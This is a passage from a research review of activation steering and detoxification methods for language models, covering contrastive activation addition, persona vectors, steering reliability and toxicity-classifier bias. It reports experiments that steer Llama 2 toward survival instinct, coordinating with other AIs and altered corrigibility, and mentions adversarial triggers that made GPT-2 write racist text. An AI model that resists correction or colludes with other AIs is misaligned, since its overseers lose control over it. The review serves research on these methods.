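Each pair consists of a multiple-choice question followed by the letter of one answer, A or B. One letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. For example, a question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and consenting counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The program records the activations at the answer letter, subtracts within each pair and averages over the data set $D$:

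$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\big(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\big)$$

Both examples in a pair contain the same question, so it cancels out. The effect of the answer letters averages out if the answer showing the behaviour is sometimes A and sometimes B. During generation, the program adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations at one layer for every token after the user's prompt.

The team steered Llama 2 Chat, which already had safety training, on seven behaviours. The table shows the probability that the 13B model assigns to the answer that matches the behaviour. The "instruction" is a request for the behaviour in the system prompt.

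| Behaviour | No steering | Vector | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring a smaller, earlier reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

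The vector scored higher than the instruction on four behaviours and lower on three, and combining them gave the highest score on five. The sycophancy vector, meant to make the model agree with the user, slightly lowered the score on these questions. In free answers from the 7B model, it did increase sycophancy, while the refusal vector had no effect. The questions also measure which statement a model endorses, and a model that chooses an answer expressing a wish to survive would not necessarily act on that wish.

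Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering had little effect on general ability. On the knowledge test MMLU, the model's average probability for the right answer was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with it. The researchers had reduced every question to two options, so guessing would score 0.5, and the worst result, 0.57, lost almost half of the model's margin over guessing. Stronger steering made the writing visibly worse.

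Vectors computed from the base Llama 2 model also worked in the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. Chat training had evidently left these directions largely unchanged.

### What changed from the 2022 method

Like the 2022 work, all these methods except the trained adapters add a vector to a frozen model's activations and scale it with an adjustable steering strength. They differ mainly in how they obtain the vector and what they use it for.

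| | Source of the vector | Calculation | Best place | Steered property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of 2022 | Gradient descent for each of 200 sentences | Difference of means | Middle layers | Sentiment |
| Activation addition | Two prompts | Single difference | Layer 6 of 48 for weddings | Topic, sentiment |
| Inference-time intervention | True and false answers | Difference of means | 48 selected heads | Truthfulness |
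| Representation engineering | Pairs of instructions or texts | Usually first principal component | Mostly middle layers | Honesty, emotion, bias and others |
| Contrastive activation addition | Hundreds of answer pairs | Difference of means | Layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model | Seven behaviours |

The newer methods take far less computation. Computing the 2022 sentiment vector took up to 100,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes, while averaging the model's own activations over the same 200 sentences takes 200 forward passes. They also need no target sentence, because the user's prompt supplies the starting activations.

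Researchers moved from steering sentiment to steering sycophancy and refusal largely because the models changed. The smallest GPT-2 could write a positive or negative sentence, but sycophancy and refusal make sense only in a model that responds to a user. By 2023, researchers had open chat models and data sets of questions about their behaviour.

Radford and colleagues had already both read and set the value of a single unit, the sentiment neuron. In 2023, Zou and colleagues extended this approach from one unit to directions across a whole layer, and from sentiment to traits that matter for safety.

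### Who cited whom

Some of these researchers knew the earlier work on controllable generation, as their citations show. Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector" from the 2022 paper and call PPLM an "early antecedent". In a table, they classify methods by what they change and how they obtain the vector. They group PPLM with the 2022 search as gradient-based searches that change activations, and activation addition with inference-time intervention as methods that use differences between prompt pairs. The table comes from a revised version that includes experiments on Llama 3, a 2024 model, so it may not reflect what influenced the original work.

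Li and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for style transfer with trained vectors. They trace the idea of changing activations to PPLM, GeDi and a 2022 diffusion model, and object that these methods need repeated forward and backward passes. That is true of PPLM but not of GeDi, which leaves activations unchanged and uses no gradients during generation. Li and colleagues also cite the sentiment-neuron paper, but only as the source of a web text dataset, apparently by mistake.

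Zou and colleagues cite the sentiment neuron, work on editing the latent codes of image generators, and the papers on activation addition and inference-time intervention, but not the 2022 paper, PPLM, GeDi or CTRL. Their work is therefore linked to PPLM and the 2022 paper indirectly, through the activation addition and inference-time intervention papers. Panickssery and colleagues cite the 2022 paper in a list of activation engineering methods, but do not cite PPLM or GeDi. They present their own method as close to activation addition.

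Activation addition and inference-time intervention can't accurately be called rediscoveries, because both papers name predecessors. The citations don't show whether representation engineering was a rediscovery. Citations are also weak evidence that earlier work influenced a paper. For example, Turner and colleagues describe inference-time intervention as an independent development, although its paper cites their earlier post about steering GPT-2-XL.

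Some later papers treat the two lines of work as one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) presents activation engineering as building on earlier control methods, including PPLM. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) describes steering vectors as an approach to controlled text generation.

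### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated most of the procedure for character traits and called the results persona vectors. As Subbiah and colleagues describe the method, a strong language model takes a description of a trait and writes instructions that bring the trait out, instructions that suppress it, and questions on many subjects. The model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scores the answers, and the program discards those that do not show the intended contrast. The vector is the average activation over all tokens of the remaining answers with the trait, minus the average for those without it.

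This vector is again a difference of means. Chen and colleagues checked the scoring model against human judgements for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Applying the method to another trait requires little more than a new description, so others could test it on more traits.

Subbiah and colleagues computed steering vectors from contrasting examples for 36 writing styles on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Early controllable generation had studied the same kind of attribute. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions worked well in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the styles that worked worst. A likely reason is that steering adds the same vector at every token, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line.

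Many vectors also had less effect when the task changed from answering short questions to writing summaries or emails. Combining up to four vectors made each style weaker, and all four methods tested for combining them lost either style or coherence.

### Reliability and lost ability

Earlier work had shown that a steering vector can have the intended effect on average but no effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others. Braun looked for the cause in the activations used to compute the vector. The study applied contrastive activation addition to 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

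Steering tended to work better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Two differences of equal length that point in opposite directions, for example, average to zero, so the average represents neither. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples formed clearly separate groups along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable for behaviours that a single direction approximates badly. Different wordings of the training prompts produced vectors with different directions but similar overall performance, so rewording the prompts did not make steering reliable.

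Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much a model can be steered before it loses other abilities. Raj tested the seven behaviours of Panickssery and colleagues in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three ability tests within a limit. Raj then required both the effect and the preserved ability to hold on new questions.

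| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength | Confirmed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The behavioural effect almost always carried over to new questions, and most settings that failed did so because the model lost ability. A setting failed unless the data made a loss above the limit unlikely, so some of the failures under the 1-point limit may be due to small samples.

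The effects were real in that random vectors of the same length produced almost none. The effects were less dependable outside the tests used for selection. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on school mathematics fell by an average of 10 points, although with only 64 questions per model, the fall was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

In free text, only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Its average score out of 4 was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Steering for more refusal did not increase refusal, which matches the earlier result on Llama 2, and hallucination rose slightly with both positive and negative steering. Success on multiple-choice questions therefore poorly predicts how a steered assistant will write.

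### Prompting, fine-tuning and the return of optimised vectors

AxBench, a benchmark published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, compared steering vectors with simpler ways of getting the same behaviour on 500 target concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat steering vectors. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some newer steering methods now beat prompting on AxBench's measures. But the only side effects AxBench checks for are loss of fluency and answers that don't fit the request.

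Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and safety, and ran 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. No method that changes activations expressed a concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. The prompts were good because a language model had written a short text for each concept. Steering still had one practical advantage, which is that its strength can be adjusted to produce stronger effects than a prompt can.

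The next table gives some of their results for the 2B model on English requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria, and the figures are changes in score relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
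| Optimised vector (SSV) | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Optimised direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Optimised direction with variable strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The difference of means performed poorly here. ReFT-r1 had more than twice the effect, with similar downsides. A-PSR, which adjusts its strength at each token, had the strongest effect and did little harm to fluency, though its answers often strayed from the request. Across the study, learned interventions generally offered a better balance than vectors computed without optimisation. However, the difference of means retained more of its effect than most methods when only a few examples were available.

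Optimisation, which researchers had dropped in 2023 to save computation, has thus returned. Dunefsky and Cohan took it up again in 2025, and SSV is especially close to the 2022 search. Both freeze the model and use gradient descent to find a vector that makes given text more probable:

$$\hat v = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{x \in D} \log p(x \mid v)$$

In 2022, the set $D$ held one sentence, whereas the tests by Yang and colleagues used 72 different responses expressing each concept. One vector cannot reproduce 72 different texts, so the search tends to find a vector that captures what they have in common.

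## Detoxification: the first safety test of these methods

The detoxification tests in the PPLM and GeDi papers measured safety only by how much of a model's text people or a classifier judged to be toxic.

### The first tests

To make GPT-2 less toxic, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer toxicity classifier on online comments and moved GPT-2's activations against the classifier's gradient. Four volunteers then labelled the output as toxic or not. Ten of the prompts were adversarial triggers, nonsense strings that an optimiser had selected for making GPT-2 write racist text. PPLM reduced the number of toxic continuations of these triggers from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 (4.6%). But the optimiser had searched for strings that worked on unsteered GPT-2, and an attacker who searched with PPLM switched on might have found more effective ones.

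The other three prompts were ordinary words for groups of people, with 50 continuations each:

| Prompt | Toxic without steering | Toxic with PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 10% | 6% |
| "Jews" | 12% | 4% |
| "Blacks" | 8% | 10% |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The total number of toxic texts fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, so the test was too small to show whether PPLM helps with prompts a user might actually write.

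Krause and colleagues tested GeDi on openings of toxic online comments. They kept only openings that a classifier could not confidently label, to get prompts that invite aggression without being openly abusive. Annotators rated 100 continuations per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). GPT2-XL averaged 1.45. GeDi lowered this to 1.17 with a guide trained on the mixed loss and to 1.13 with one trained without the classification loss. Steering did not reduce language quality, which was 3.23 on a four-point scale without steering, 3.44 with the first guide and 3.25 with the second.

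The two papers used different prompts, base models and rating scales, so their results cannot show which method detoxifies better.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced a common test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, which defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, and 77,000 were not.

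A model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the Perspective API scores their toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Both numbers describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they can be high even when toxic text is uncommon. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, which is the result we would expect if every continuation had a 2.6% chance of being toxic. The real rate per continuation is probably somewhat higher, because toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts. Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with the same model and found that 4.2% were toxic.

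Gehman and colleagues compared five ways of detoxifying the smallest GPT-2:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| Control tokens for "toxic" and "non-toxic" | 0.49 | 44% | 84% |
| Ban on a list of offensive words | 0.48 | 43% | 81% |
| Learned bonus for non-toxic tokens | 0.46 | 39% | 80% |
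| Further training on non-toxic documents | 0.37 | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 0.32 | 17% | 49% |

Banning words did little to reduce toxicity, since a sentence can be hostile without containing a banned word. The control tokens, modelled on CTRL and on Ficler and Goldberg's film-review model, did even less. GPT-2 was trained with them only in a short extra round, and their weak effect fits the later finding by Korbak and colleagues that labels work better the earlier they appear in training.

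CTRL's own codes also gave weak protection. On the non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 50% with the code for web pages and 44% with the code for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia code made a clearer difference when CTRL wrote without a prompt, so the prompts seem to have influenced the output more than the code did.

PPLM's first place is less certain than it appears in the table. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, so it was tested on only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If all prompts were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 17% over 10 continuations would correspond to 37% over 25, well above the 23% for further training. Because prompts differ in risk, the true figure for 25 continuations lies between 17% and 37%.

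None of the methods reliably prevented toxic text. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, steered or not, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but some were innocuous fragments ending in an opening quotation mark or words such as "full of". Gehman and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data and found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus were toxic by the same measure.

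### Experts trained on toxic comments

Liu and colleagues ran DExperts on 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, with GPT-2 Large as the base model. They fine-tuned the expert on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. The results below are for experts of the same size as the base model.

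| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| The non-toxic expert on its own | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic documents | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts with only the anti-expert | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

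Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the anti-expert, whereas in the sentiment test, steering away from negative text had done little without an expert on positive text. This is probably because ordinary text is already non-toxic, so moving away from toxicity is enough, while text that isn't negative may still be neutral.

The anti-expert needs little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor, DExperts detoxified GPT-2 about as well as GeDi did. It also cut the toxicity probability of a small version of GPT-3 from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only 100 tokens at each step.

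Human annotators also judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2, but the effect was smaller. When comparing single continuations, they rated DExperts less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic. Most single continuations from either model are harmless, so most pairs show no difference in toxicity. The benchmark's measures instead use the worst of 25 continuations, which magnifies a change in rare events.

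PPLM had almost no effect in this test, though it ranked first in the earlier one. The two tests used different base models, classifiers and numbers of continuations.

### When most alarms are false

A low toxicity score is useful only if the scorer is accurate. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) checked this with human raters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. The DeepMind team included Sumanth Dathathri, first author on the PPLM paper.

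They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on filtered web pages and combined three interventions. The first removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The second was PPLM, which alone lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 25%, between the two earlier results. The third was an output filter that generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that a separate classifier labeled safe, or the least toxic if none passed. Together, the three cut toxicity probability from 44% to 1% on non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 8% on toxic ones.

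The annotators confirmed that the text had become less toxic, and they generally gave lower toxicity ratings to the methods with lower automatic scores. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that the Perspective API still rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

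Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a classifier catches every toxic text and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags about 109, and 9 of those are harmless. If only one is toxic, it flags about 11, and 10 of those are harmless. A developer who keeps lowering the toxicity score from that point mainly removes harmless text. With the Perspective API, much of that text mentions minorities.

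The strictest data filter also made the model worse overall. It kept 22% of the documents, and the model trained on them predicted web text only about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than a third as many parameters. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for the sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

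Prediction loss can also hide such damage. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that an output filter accepts a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, and suppose this is never below $\epsilon$. The filtered distribution is $q(x) = p(x)\,a(x)/Z$. Since $Z$, the overall acceptance rate, is at most 1, $q(x)$ is at least $\epsilon\,p(x)$, and therefore

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log q(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\log p(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\log \epsilon$$

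A filter that rejected 99 out of 100 texts about actresses would raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046 per token. Hardly anyone would notice this increase in a typical evaluation, even though the model would have almost stopped writing about actresses.

### Minority dialects

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) looked at dialect in more detail in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They detoxified a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 using four methods (further training, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter). They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African-American English, equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English, and harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

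PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. That ratio rose to almost 400 as GeDi's strength increased.

The last figure should be interpreted with care. GeDi's usual strength of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities, so Xu and colleagues set it to 0.3 for their main comparison. Perplexity on existing tweets measures how strongly a steered model avoids such text, and it can rise sharply while the model still writes fluently, as GeDi's quality ratings suggest. That avoidance is still a problem if the model needs to cover a dialect.

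Crowdworkers gave more direct evidence by comparing each detoxified model's continuations with GPT-2's on 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but over 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's. Annotators judged GeDi's text more relevant only half as often on African-American English prompts as on White-Aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups are associated with the toxic label. A classifier learns both patterns, and any method that follows the classifier steers away from the dialect and the names along with the insults. Xu and colleagues expect similar failures in sentiment control, because sentiment data are often biased too. Gehman and colleagues had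 warned in 2020 that filtering training data with the Perspective API could remove text by African-American authors.

Welbl and colleagues also found that detoxification hurt predictions of African-American English more than of White-Aligned English. In response to the wider objection, they argue that current methods have this trade-off but that it may be avoidable, particularly if classifiers become less biased. Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation and training methods that tolerate biased labels, though they considered the existing methods far from perfect.

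Some of the measured gap between dialects also came from the automatic scorer. After heavy data filtering, toxicity probability was 22% when the prompts were tweets in African-American English and 14% when they were White-Aligned tweets. Human raters found little toxicity in either case, with scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error.

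### Activation addition on the same prompts

In a revised version of their paper, Turner and colleagues tested activation addition on random sets of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored each continuation individually, so their figures are not comparable with the worst-of-25 scores above.

| Method | Base model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | OPT | 0.134 | 8.9 |
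| Instruction in the prompt | OPT | 0.200 | 54.3 |
| PREADD | OPT | 0.122 | 56.6 |
| Activation addition | OPT | 0.112 | 13.8 |
| FUDGE | GPT-2 Medium | 0.128 | 22.1 |
| Air-Decoding | GPT-2 Large | 0.185 | 48.3 |
| No steering | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 6.3 |
| Activation addition | LLaMA-3 | 0.108 | 6.7 |

Steering lowered toxicity by 16% on OPT and by 5% on LLaMA-3. Turner and colleagues' comparison with other methods doesn't support their claim that this is the state of the art in detoxification. They copied the results for three decoding-time methods, PREADD, FUDGE and Air-Decoding, from earlier papers. FUDGE and Air-Decoding ran on GPT-2 models, and the table has no score for unsteered GPT-2, so a reader can't tell how much either method reduced toxicity.

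PREADD offers the fairest comparison because it also used OPT. Activation addition's toxicity score is 0.010 lower than PREADD's, and its text is much more fluent. The team left out another method with a reported toxicity of 0.043 because they could not reproduce the result and considered its perplexity of 54.6 too high for practical use, though PREADD's perplexity is even higher. The comparison also omits GeDi and DExperts. Unsteered LLaMA-3 was only slightly more toxic than steered OPT, so changing the model helped about as much as steering it.

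### The end of the Perspective API

Scores copied from earlier papers are also unreliable because Google retrained the Perspective API without publishing version numbers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. A gap of 0.010 between results from different years could be due entirely to changes in the scorer.

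Researchers still used both tools in 2026. Surana and colleagues repeated the DExperts experiment on the smallest GPT-2, and every steered continuation of their RealToxicityPrompts sample scored below 0.5 for toxicity. With prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs, 98.5% of continuations scored below that threshold. They interpret the drop as a sign that the method is brittle. The 98.5% figure may be too high, however, because the Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate speech, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Steering also increased the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds.

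Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and found that 61 used the Perspective API to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. If a developer uses it for both, the test cannot reveal the errors that the filter introduced. For example, a model that has stopped mentioning gay people because of the filter gets a better score.

Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score new text on the same scale as the older papers. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can still study how the classifier behaved.

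Other recent work measures which requests a model complies with. In 2025, Maini and colleagues counted how often harmful requests succeeded, and in 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested steered models separately for bias, truthfulness and safety.

### Toxicity scores and honesty

The Perspective API scores a short piece of text without information about the speaker, the conversation or the facts. "The bridge is safe to cross" gets the same score whether the bridge is sound or about to collapse. Polite lies and calm instructions for making a poison can therefore score as completely non-toxic, while a blunt but truthful answer may score as more toxic.

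Welbl and colleagues state that toxicity is only one aspect of the harm a language model can do. But Hartmann and colleagues found papers that used the toxicity score as a measure of language model safety without acknowledging that the two differ.

Krause and colleagues suggested that GeDi could filter out misinformation if it had the right training data. Its arithmetic would work for any label, but the guide, a small model trained on labelled examples, would have to recognise false statements from the text alone. It might instead learn what misinformation usually sounds like. Inference-time intervention uses the language model's own activations, a possible source of evidence that a toxicity classifier does not use.

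The mistakes of toxicity classifiers are still relevant to this later work. A classifier that has learned to associate "gay" with abuse confuses a text's subject with the attribute it should detect. The lie detector of Zou and colleagues made the same mistake with text about lying.
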